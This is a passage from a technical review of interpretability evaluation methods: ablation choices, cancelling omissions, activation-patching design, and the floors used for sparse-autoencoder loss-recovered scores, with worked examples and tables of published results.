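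Zhang and colleagues tested whether fitted constants help circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The constants improved agreement on both for some circuits in the Python docstring task, but large gaps remained on IOI. Spoofing is therefore probably not the main reason those IOI circuits fail to reproduce mistakes. The test isn't conclusive, because fitting a constant to the average loss gives little weight to rare mistakes.

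Optimal ablation seems most informative when a circuit fails. If even the most helpful constants can't restore the behaviour, the circuit is almost certainly missing information about the input. A success shows only that the circuit's components can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network is held at favourable values, not that they normally do.

### Omissions whose errors cancel

Fitting the replacement value can improve a circuit's score, and so can searching for components to leave out, as automated methods do. The standard faithfulness test, which Arora and colleagues and many others use, ablates all the left-out components at once, so it can't distinguish components that do nothing from components whose effects cancel.

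Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference, and two omitted parts contribute +5 and −5. The full network's logit difference is 3 + 5 − 5 = 3.

| Omitted parts ablated with zeros | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0 |
| Only the part contributing +5 | −2 | 5 |
| Only the part contributing −5 | 8 | 5 |

The standard test ablates both parts and gives the circuit a perfect score, although ablating either part alone would change the output by more than the circuit contributes.

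Other replacement values can also hide the problem. If the two parts swap signs on half of the prompts, both average 0, so mean ablation gives the same result as zero ablation. If the experimenter resamples both parts from the same other prompt, their contributions still cancel. Resampling each part from a different prompt would sometimes expose the problem, because their contributions could then have the same sign. Optimal ablation would not expose it, because any two constants that add up to 0 leave the loss unchanged.

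Searching for small circuits makes cancellation more likely. A hundred candidate components form 4,950 pairs and many more larger groups, and a search that minimises loss will favour any group whose errors offset one another. Omitting a component can even correct the output of a faulty circuit. If the output is too low by 2, leaving out a component that contributes −2 raises it to the correct value.

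### The dispute over weight-sparse circuits

This problem became part of a debate about weight-sparse transformers, language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* prunes these models to small circuits by learning which components to keep for a narrow task and replacing the rest with their average values over the training text.

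In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori replicated the main results in small two-layer models and then examined the circuits. In one experiment, Drori made up a nonsense task in which the next word should be "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that gave the required word about 95% probability. The real task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10 components. It is some reassurance that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but pruning still found a compact mechanism for something the model had no reason to do.

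Drori also compared components before and after pruning. One attention head focused on the name in the original model but spread its attention evenly over the whole text in the pruned model. Some components responded to different things in the two models.

Another experiment used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first. Drori pruned the model using only sentences whose names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The original model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss to analyse. Many of the circuits from those runs gave almost no probability to the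 right pronoun when both names had the same gender.

These results are strong evidence that a small circuit with a low loss can misrepresent the model. They are less direct evidence about the original circuits, because Drori pruned with zeros after finding that they usually gave smaller circuits than averages. Drori later wrote that averages might have been more faithful, but would have added about 100 components to the circuit for choosing "she" or "he". One commenter had generally found the opposite, that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training makes models easier to understand.

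In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition suggested that the pruning was selecting important components whose effects cancelled. Drori's experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly, and they point to another cause. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before the model produces its output. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what remains, and a weak push towards the right word becomes a strong one. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their original values, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Fixing them made circuits generalise better in one model and worse in another, so normalisation is at most part of the explanation.

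Circuits can also depend heavily on the replacement value used to find them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits using activations from corrupted prompts, then re-tests some of them using average activations. Accuracy on the docstring task fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The circuits that still worked with a different replacement method generally kept most of the network's connections.

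*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tries to explain individual weights across the full training distribution instead of pruning the model for one task. This avoids choosing omissions to suit a narrow set of prompts, but it does not show whether the pruned circuits are faithful.

### Random and adversarial ablation

The comment on Drori's post proposed ablating varying subsets of the omitted components instead of all of them at once. If none of these components matters, the choice of subset should make no difference. Wang and colleagues' strict completeness test applied a similar idea to subsets of the circuit.

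In the example where two parts contribute +5 and −5, ablating both gives an error of 0. If a coin flip decides whether to ablate each part, exactly one is ablated half the time, and the average squared error is 12.5. An adversary (an optimiser that searches for the most damaging subset) ablates only one part, which gives a squared error of 25.

Researchers have developed these tests furthest in parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler pieces that add up to the originals. A separate network estimates how important each piece is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) then multiplies each piece by a mask:

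**mask = importance + (1 − importance) × r**

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from fully removed to fully present. Training penalises differences between the masked network's output and the original's.

The stricter test also excludes explanations that only memorise answers. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine giving every training input its own piece, which reproduces the network's output on that input, and adding one leftover piece so that all the pieces sum to the original weights. If the experimenter keeps only the right piece for each input, the output is perfect, but the experimenter learns nothing about how the network works. Leaving in some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces would interfere with the output and so expose the problem.

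When Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to language models, they found that random masks weren't enough, because an adversary could still find masks that made the predictions worse than random. They therefore also trained against an adversary that adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible.

They tested the result on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 counted as important at each position in the text. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. With random masks, the loss rose to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training compute. When they kept only the pieces with an importance above 0, it rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12%.

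Random masking was the easier test here, although it was the harder one in the cancellation example. On average, it leaves half of each unimportant piece in place, which reduces the effect of wrongly omitting something useful. Random masking is good at exposing cancellation but can understate the effect of ordinary omissions, so it should supplement complete ablation.

### How strong the adversary should be

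The adversarial results depended heavily on how long the adversary searched. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions after different numbers of optimisation steps:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary had therefore made the network confidently wrong by changing only pieces that the decomposition had marked as at least partly unimportant. An adversarial score is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the adversary took.

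Bushnaq and colleagues think their decomposition should be more robust than this, but they don't want it to withstand every adversary. Networks may contain many inactive mechanisms that each add a little noise. Suppose 50 of them each add 0.1 to the output and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the output unchanged, and removing a random half typically changes it by about 0.5. An adversary can remove only the negative ones and change the output by 5, the same error as in the earlier example with two important parts. A strict adversarial test would reject both explanations, although the one that leaves out the noise seems reasonable.

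They solve this by making the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of inputs. Random noise differs between inputs, so values that exploit it on one input should have little effect on the others, whereas a systematic fault should appear on many. They can't do this when they study a single prompt, so they let the adversary control only the pieces that the original decomposition marked as active on that prompt, and they mask the others at random.

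*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a different worst-case test, which guarantees that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's across a continuous range of inputs. The test holds the complement at fixed replacement values, so a circuit could still pass if it omitted two parts that cancelled each other on every input in that range.

Bushnaq and colleagues have no general rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest considering which ablations a researcher might realistically make when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. For example, someone removing a model's knowledge of biology needs the remaining pieces to still work, but doesn't need protection against a mask tuned to the noise in one unrelated sentence.

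## Choosing clean and corrupted inputs and the direction of patching

Optimal and adversarial ablation both use an optimiser to find replacement activations, but researchers more often take them from a run on a second input. They then have to choose how this input differs from the original and which of the two to run the network on while they swap activations. Both choices affect which components look important.

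### How activation patching works

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a network into another. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it to study how language models count letters. A clean prompt reads "The number of a's in apple is", and the corrupted prompt replaces "apple" with "ada", which changes the answer from 1 to 2. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

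1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored clean one, and record the output.

The result is usually a share of the gap between the first two runs:

**recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)**

Suppose the logit of "1" minus the logit of "2" is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching. Patching the component then recovers 6/8, or 75%, of the gap between the clean and corrupted values. Repeating the patched run for every component shows where in the model the difference between the prompts matters.

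A patch can also score well by damaging the model. If the model no longer favours either answer, the logit difference rises from −4 to 0 and the recovered share is 50%, although the patch restored nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns about this false positive and advises checking each answer's score separately.

### What the corrupted prompt tests

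Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country the person leads. Patching will find components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss those that represent the fact that the answer is a country, because this is true of both prompts.

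In the IOI task, the clean prompt mentions John and Mary, then John again, and the answer is Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt it, including these:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, then Mary | The answer becomes John, the first name instead of the second | The answer's identity and position |
| Mary, John, then Mary | The answer becomes John, but is still the second name | The answer's identity only |
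| John, Mary, then Alice | No name appears twice | Detection of the repeated name |
| Alice, Bob, then Charlie | Every name changes and none appears twice | All the components that handle names or their repetition |

The first two corrupted prompts each have a definite answer that is wrong for the clean prompt, so patching in their activations deletes the original information and also inserts misleading information (spoofing). The prompt with three unrelated names has no correct answer, so patching from it doesn't insert one.

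Zhang and Nanda showed how much the choice matters by patching attention heads in GPT-2 small one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured logit difference, they detected one of the three main heads that copy the name to the output and three of the four heads that steer them. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected all three copying heads and none of the steering heads. All these heads belong to the published circuit, so a researcher who used only one type of corruption would have missed much of it.

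The choice of corrupted prompt can also prevent a metric from detecting some components. Restoring a head that lowers the right name's probability should lower it further, but a probability can't fall below zero. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the original answer's probability was already about 0.05%, and the probability metric detected neither of the two known heads of this kind. Logit difference could still detect them because it can be negative.

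Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for learning what a component does, and broad changes for testing a finished circuit. A narrow change leaves most of the proposed mechanism untested. By this standard, a prompt with three unrelated names is a better source of replacement values for an IOI faithfulness score than a prompt with the original names swapped.

### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

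The three-run procedure restores clean activations in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run. Despite the names, neither has to involve random noise.

The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose a component combines two inputs that are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run.

| How the component combines its inputs | Clean output | Corrupted output | Clean run, one input corrupted | Corrupted run, one input restored |
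|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: on if either input is on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND: on only if both are on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the inputs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting one input of an OR gate in a clean run doesn't change the output, because the other input is still on, while restoring one input in a corrupted run restores the full output. With an AND gate, corrupting one input is enough to remove the output, and restoring only one has no effect. If the inputs are summed instead, patching in either direction detects each of them.

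Corrupting a component therefore tests whether it is necessary when everything else is clean, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient when everything else is corrupted. Neither result implies the other, and a zero effect in one direction doesn't show that the network ignores the component.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small behave roughly like OR gates, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they make up for only about 70% of the main head's lost contribution. Corrupting the main head would therefore still reveal about 30% of its effect.

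"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than it seems to. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. If random words replace both in the corrupted prompt, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize". But the restored activation comes from a run in which the attention head had already copied "Nobel". The neuron is therefore sufficient to pass on the result, although it could not have produced it alone.

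With symmetric pairs, the labels "necessary" and "sufficient" depend on which prompt the researcher calls clean. An OR gate for "output Mary" is an AND gate for "don't output Mary", because the OR gate turns off only when both inputs are off. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) handles this problem in 160 prompt pairs about short-term and long-term preferences by restoring activations in both directions and treating the disruption of one preference as the recovery of the other. It does not claim that a single circuit is both necessary and sufficient.

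### Four tests of a circuit

A researcher can test a whole circuit by patching either the circuit or its complement, in either direction. Miller and colleagues describe the four resulting tests. The table shows how they apply to circuits that contain only one of the two parts that matter. In the chain, one part feeds the other, which produces the output.

| Test | Result for a correct circuit | Half of an OR gate | Half of an AND gate | Half of a chain |
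|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the circuit in a clean run | Behaviour disappears | Survives (fail) | Disappears (pass) | Disappears (pass) |
| Restore the circuit in a corrupted run | Behaviour returns | Returns (pass) | Stays absent (fail) | Returns (pass) |
| Corrupt the complement in a clean run | Behaviour survives | Survives (pass) | Disappears (fail) | Disappears (fail) |
| Restore the complement in a corrupted run | Behaviour stays absent | Returns (fail) | Stays absent (pass) | Returns (fail) |

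No single test detects all three omissions, but the usual faithfulness and completeness tests do so together. The faithfulness test corrupts the complement and misses the other half of the OR gate, while the completeness test corrupts the circuit and misses the other half of the AND gate and of the chain.

Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run is a more lenient test of faithfulness for an incomplete circuit than corrupting everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues explain that the restored activations can affect the output through parts of the model outside the circuit. If the researcher corrupts those parts instead, information about the clean input can reach the output only through the circuit.

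Published scores come from both tests. Of seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared, four corrupted the complement and three restored the circuit. The original IOI study corrupted the complement, while the original study of the Python docstring circuit restored the circuit, so their faithfulness scores do not measure the same thing.

Automated circuit searches have mostly corrupted clean runs, so they are likely to miss parts of OR gates. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) modified three search algorithms to patch in both directions and tested them on GPT-2 small, using three tasks (IOI, greater-than and grammatical agreement) and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections.

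Circuits found with both directions were about as faithful as equally large ones found by corruption alone, but removing them did more damage, so the combined search gave more complete circuits. Circuits found only by restoration were less faithful, as expected from the gate example. The smallest faithful circuit needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs every input of an OR gate but only one input of an AND gate.

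Chen and colleagues also used the two searches to sort connections by gate type. They labelled connections found only by corruption as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as sums. In IOI, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, which fits the idea that these heads are backups. However, if one search returns a much larger circuit than the other, this method will mislabel some sums as AND or OR gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since used the same classification to study how circuits change during post-training.

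### Gaussian noise or matched words

Writing matched prompts takes work, so some researchers corrupt the clean prompt automatically. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how models recall facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the numbers that represent words at the model's input) of the subject's name, then restored clean activations at different layers. They called this causal tracing, and some researchers now use the name for any restoration of clean activations.

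Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting prompts with noise to corrupting them with matched swaps, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and 500 IOI prompts with GPT-2 small. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's word embeddings, as in the 2022 work.

On factual recall, noise produced a clear peak in the importance of MLP blocks around layer 16, while swaps produced hardly any. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers were restored together. But on addition and subtraction in a larger model, GPT-J, swaps gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise, and on multiplication the two nearly matched. On the greater-than task, the two methods picked out mostly different attention heads, and those found with swaps agreed better with earlier research.

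Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was pushing the model off-distribution, and looked for evidence in the IOI heads that copy the answer. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. They attended to the new answer in the same way after a swap, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that direct their attention recovered 104% of the logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing the information about which name to copy.

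This evidence covers only a few heads, and Zhang and Nanda did not claim that results from noise were illusory. They recommended swapping words whenever possible and using noise only when no suitable words exist. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had largely stopped using noise, especially because it sometimes failed to corrupt the prompt. At a slightly lower noise level than the 2022 work used, the model could still give the right answer.

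Researchers still use noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows the 2022 procedure to locate stored facts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studies how models judge sources, using the same noise level and averaging over 10 random draws. It also caps the most extreme scores, because the noise sometimes barely changed the output, which left the scores' denominator close to zero.

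Noise had mixed results in a more recent test. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. They corrupted the phrase with either noise or common English words, using 30 prompts and five random draws for each. In a separate check, noise had garbled six of 10 outputs.

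The recovered share differed by only about three percentage points or less between noise and English words when the final position's activation was restored at layer 7, 15 or 31, or when the output of the last MLP block was restored. At layer 3, however, the share was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. Attention heads were still moving information from the rest of the phrase at that stage, and noise had made those positions unreadable to them.

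At layer 3, Kulumba and colleagues' figures show lower recovery with noise, although they conclude that noise inflates early-layer recovery. Noise did raise scores when they corrupted clean runs. Corrupting the final position with noise removed more than 100% of the French signal, compared with about 95% with English words. Both results make sense if noise destroys more than the trigger, since the extra damage makes corruption look more harmful and restoration less effective. Their advice to check any corruption method against an alternative seems sound.

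The problem also arises with images. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted the input images of several vision-language models by blurring them or adding noise with a diffusion process. For most models, causal importance correlated only weakly with spatial alignment under both methods, so the main finding held. But LLaVA-NeXT's correlation changed from 0.042 with noise to −0.022 with blur.

### Replacing the subject with a fitted constant

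Li and Janson corrupted the subject of a factual prompt in a third way, by replacing the embeddings of its words with a constant fitted by gradient descent. They compared this with adding noise, using GPT-2 XL. They fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and tested both methods on the rest.

| Measure | Noise | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, clean prompt | 30.6% | 30.6% |
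| Probability of the right answer, corrupted prompt | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Highest recovered share, five attention layers at the last token | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average recovered share, windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The constant produced a higher peak (at layers 30–34) and made the middle layers appear less important. The different floors don't explain the higher peak, because a share of 42.6% corresponds to roughly 9 percentage points of probability and 20.2% to roughly 4. Noise leaves traces of the original subject in the embeddings, while the constant removes them completely.

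Part of the higher peak may come from the fitting, because Li and Janson chose the constants to minimize the shortfall after restoration. Such fitting would tend to raise recovered shares at every layer, so it can't easily explain the low shares in the middle layers. The sharper contrast is therefore better evidence for their method than the peak alone. It doesn't prove that the layers at the peak store the fact, since restoring a late layer can pass on what earlier layers computed.

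### When good pairs are hard to find

Patching copies activations position by position, so matched prompts need the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in corresponding places. Li and Janson point out that adding "not" to "Paris is a city" breaks this match, because every later word moves one place to the right. Changing the order of two directions or misspelling a word can cause the same problem. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models handle damaged prompts, could patch only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because removing words or adding distracting ones changed the prompt's length.

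Clean and corrupted inputs are even harder to choose for broad behaviours. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that changing an instruction may change the whole task, and that the score of one next word is a poor measure of whether a model is following instructions. Inputs meant to change only an agent's goal raise a similar difficulty. Open-ended answers may have no correct label to measure, so *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses the model's own sampled response as the reference and pads the input to match its length.

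Other researchers change the relationship between words instead of the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studies prompts that teach a model to give opposites by listing examples such as "Hot → Cold" and "Big → Small". Its corrupted prompts keep the second word of each pair but replace the first, giving "House → Cold" and "Eagle → Small". The final question stays the same, so researchers can use patching to look for components that represent the idea of an opposite.

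For reward models, which score how good a response is, *reward-lens* (2026) uses the preferred and rejected responses in existing training data as pairs, which saves the work of writing them. But two responses to the same prompt may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, in which case researchers can't tell from patching which difference matters.

*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that models can react to any change in a prompt, including in ways unrelated to the edit's purpose, so researchers should compare a targeted edit with one that preserves the meaning. Its argument concerns models' outputs, but the same control would suit patching. In IOI, a researcher could change "store" to "shop" and check that patching the same components has little effect.

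Close matching can also leave too much information in place. In the greater-than pair that Li and Janson use, 1889 becomes 1801. The corrupted activations still contain the century, so a circuit can score well without the components that read it. That is reasonable if the claim is only about the last two digits, but not if it is about how the model handles the whole year.

Swapping two names leaks more information about the correct answer, because the corrupted prompt's answer is always the other name. A later component that suppresses whichever name it receives could turn this wrong answer back into the right one. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones drawn at random prevents this.

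## Choosing the floor of a loss-recovered score

When researchers test a circuit, changing the replacement value usually changes both the circuit's performance and the floor. In tests of sparse autoencoders, the floor can change while the measured performance stays the same, because the experimenter replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it and uses ablation only to set the 0% point.

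### How the score works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it to reproduce the activation accurately from few features, hoping that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

Researchers usually test an autoencoder by replacing the language model's original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, running the later layers and measuring the model's cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and an extra nat means that the typical probability of the right token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

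*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the standard procedure as three runs over the same text: one with the original activations, one with the reconstructions and one with zeros. The run with zeros supplies the floor. The score is the share of the damage from zeroing that the reconstruction avoids:

**loss recovered = (floor loss − spliced loss) / (floor loss − original loss)**

Rearranging the formula makes the floor's effect easier to see:

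**loss recovered = 1 − added loss / (floor loss − original loss)**

Here the added loss is the spliced loss minus the original loss. As with faithfulness, a worse floor raises the score of any reconstruction that adds loss. Suppose the original loss is 2 and the spliced loss is 3.

| Floor loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 13 | 1 − 1/11 = 91% |
| 7 | 1 − 1/5 = 80% |
| 4 | 1 − 1/2 = 50% |

The autoencoder raises the loss by the same amount in every row, so the score's shortfall from 100% is inversely proportional to the gap between the floor and the original loss. With an original loss of 2, moving the floor from 13 to 7 turns a shortfall of 9% into 9% × 11/5 ≈ 20%. Readers can convert a published score to a different floor only if they know the original loss and both floors.

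### Published losses under two floors

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduces a type of autoencoder that computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The paper uses zero ablation as the floor but also reports the original, spliced and zero-ablation losses, so readers can recompute the scores.

One test model, Gemma-7B, had an original loss of 2.54. A simple alternative floor is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so this floor is ln(256,000), or 12.45. Zeroing the residual stream at the last layer gives the same loss, because it leaves the model no information for predicting the next token. The table compares the two floors for four autoencoders of the older, standard type.

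| Where the autoencoder was spliced in | Added loss | Zero-ablation loss | Score with zero-ablation floor | Score with uniform-guess floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 0.64 | 16.15 | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 0.90 | 30.36 | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 0.03 | 2.59 | 32.8% | 99.7% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 3.23 | 26.11 | 86.3% | 67.4% |

Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 makes Gemma assign high probability to wrong tokens, which raises its loss to 30.36, far above the loss of a uniform guess. A reconstruction that reduced Gemma to guessing uniformly would still recover 64% of the loss, so most of the range between 0% and 100% covers models that predict worse than chance.

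The floor also changes which of the two residual-stream autoencoders scores higher. The layer 13 autoencoder does more damage than the layer 6 autoencoder, but it scores higher under zero ablation because zeroing is much more harmful at layer 13. With the same floor for both, the layer 6 autoencoder scores higher.

A single floor for the whole model isn't always better, as the MLP outputs show. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 13 adds only 0.045 to the loss, and the autoencoder avoids about a third of that increase. This 33% is a reasonable measure of how much of the block's contribution the autoencoder preserved. With the uniform-guess floor, the autoencoder scores 99.7%, but replacing the output with zeros would still score 99.5%, so the score measures how well the model still works and hardly tests the autoencoder.

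A zero floor can also raise an autoencoder's score for outputting a constant. At MLP layer 6, one standard autoencoder averaged only 0.2 active features per token, yet it recovered 42% of the loss. With no features active, an autoencoder outputs a fixed vector learned in training. Most of the 42% probably came from that vector, which carries no information about the text. With a floor based on mean ablation, the vector would add little or nothing to the score.

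The choice of floor doesn't change which of two autoencoders scores higher at the same site in the same model, provided that the floor is worse than the original loss. The zero floor is therefore defensible in a paper that mainly compares two designs. But a floor with a high loss makes large differences between autoencoders look small. At residual layer 13, a standard autoencoder with about 30 active features added 0.36 to the loss and scored 98.7%, while a gated one with about 32 added 0.11 and scored 99.6%.

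### The GPT-4 autoencoder and compute equivalents

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, about five-sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

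Both figures can be right because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose training with a tenth of the compute raises the loss by 0.2, and zeroing the residual stream raises it by about 11. The shortfall is then 0.2/11, or 1.8%, and the score is 98.2%.

Gao and colleagues prefer the second figure, the compute equivalent, which is the share of the original training compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the spliced model. They argue that raw loss is hard to interpret in absolute terms, and that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation can score well. The compute equivalent doesn't require choosing a floor because it involves no ablation.

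*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports losses that allow a rough version of this comparison for the open Pythia models. Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 2.967, which rose to 3.205 with a standard autoencoder spliced in. That is slightly worse than the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, which had a loss of 3.190. Pythia-1.4B has about a fifth of the parameters and, since all the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, took roughly a fifth of the compute to train.

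If the floor were a uniform guess over Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, the same autoencoder would recover 97% of the loss. Replacing all of Pythia-6.9B with Pythia-70M, which has a hundredth of the parameters, would recover 80%. A replacement can therefore score 80% or even 97% and still miss much of what the larger model learned.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has objected that compute equivalents are hard to obtain, because they require knowing precisely how loss depends on compute. The difficulty seems manageable when a developer has already trained a family of smaller models. Bushnaq and colleagues used an even easier method, comparing their decomposed model with earlier checkpoints of the original model. This probably gives higher compute equivalents, because a model partway through training usually has a higher loss than one whose training was planned to end at that point.

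Another objection is that compute equivalents are hard to compare between sites. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the attention output at layer 13 adds only 0.014 to the loss, compared with 27.8 for the residual stream at the same layer. Even with a useless autoencoder for the attention output, the model would lose almost no compute. Researchers could correct for this by dividing the compute lost to the autoencoder by the compute lost to ablating the site, but then they would have to choose a floor again.

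### Zero, mean and shuffled-label floors

Zero ablation remains a common floor. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used it in a benchmark of more than 200 autoencoders, and *Aligned Training* (2026) follows the same protocol. Zero ablation is practical partly because it needs no reference set.

*Aligned Training* also reports explained variance, which measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation itself. A reconstruction that always equals the average activation scores 0% on this measure. It could score well above 0% on loss recovered, where the 0% baseline is the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros. Many evaluations report both percentages even though their baselines differ.

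Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used zero ablation of the residual stream to test autoencoders with far fewer learned values in their dictionaries. On Qwen2.5-3B, the most compressed version retained 84% of the loss recovered by a full-size one, with 293 times fewer values. This is one loss-recovered score divided by another. The original loss cancels out of such a ratio, but the floor doesn't:

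**share retained = (floor loss − compressed loss) / (floor loss − full-size loss)**

If the full-size autoencoder had a spliced loss of 2.5 and the compressed one had 4, the compressed autoencoder would retain 86% of the full-size autoencoder's loss-recovered score with a floor of 13 and 67% with a floor of 7.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) set the floor with mean ablation, which they describe as more stringent than the usual zero ablation. They trained autoencoders on attention heads in the IOI circuit and measured how much of the logit difference each one recovered. With this floor, an autoencoder gets no credit for reproducing what the task's prompts share, such as grammar and syntax. Almost all the autoencoders still came within about 20% of full recovery, with fewer than 25 features active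 per example.

They also used mean ablation as a target, to test whether an autoencoder had missed anything the task needs. They replaced each activation with the average activation plus the autoencoder's error, which is the part of the original activation missing from the reconstruction. If the error contains nothing useful, performance should fall as far as it does under mean ablation. Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 in the original model, 0.3 under mean ablation and 0.9 in this test. The error has preserved 0.6 of a possible 3.0, or 20%, so the score is 80%.

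Causal scrubbing sets the floor at the model's loss on shuffled labels. The model makes its usual predictions, but the experimenter scores each one against the correct answer to a randomly chosen input. Suppose there are two equally common answers and the model always gives the right one a probability of 90%, so its loss is 0.105. After shuffling, the label matches the model's favoured answer half the time, and the loss rises to 1.204.

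A model that assigned each answer a probability of 50% regardless of the input would have a loss of 0.693. With shuffled labels as the floor, that model recovers 46% of the loss. Redwood Research accepted a floor with a higher loss than this because it wanted to explain why a model makes its particular predictions, including the confident ones. Someone with no explanation could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, which is what shuffling simulates.

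This floor suits resampling, because running the whole model on a random input and keeping the original label gives the same average loss. It also stays the same whichever part of the model is studied. It would be less suitable for an explanation tested with averages, because averages tend to produce outputs closer to the uninformed guess, so scores would start well above 0%.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that scores normalised by zero ablation are not comparable with scores normalised by mean ablation. Zero-ablation scores from different sites may not be comparable with each other either, since in the Gemma figures the zero-ablation loss ranged from 2.56 to 30.36 within one model.

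### Why scores fall below 0% or exceed 100%

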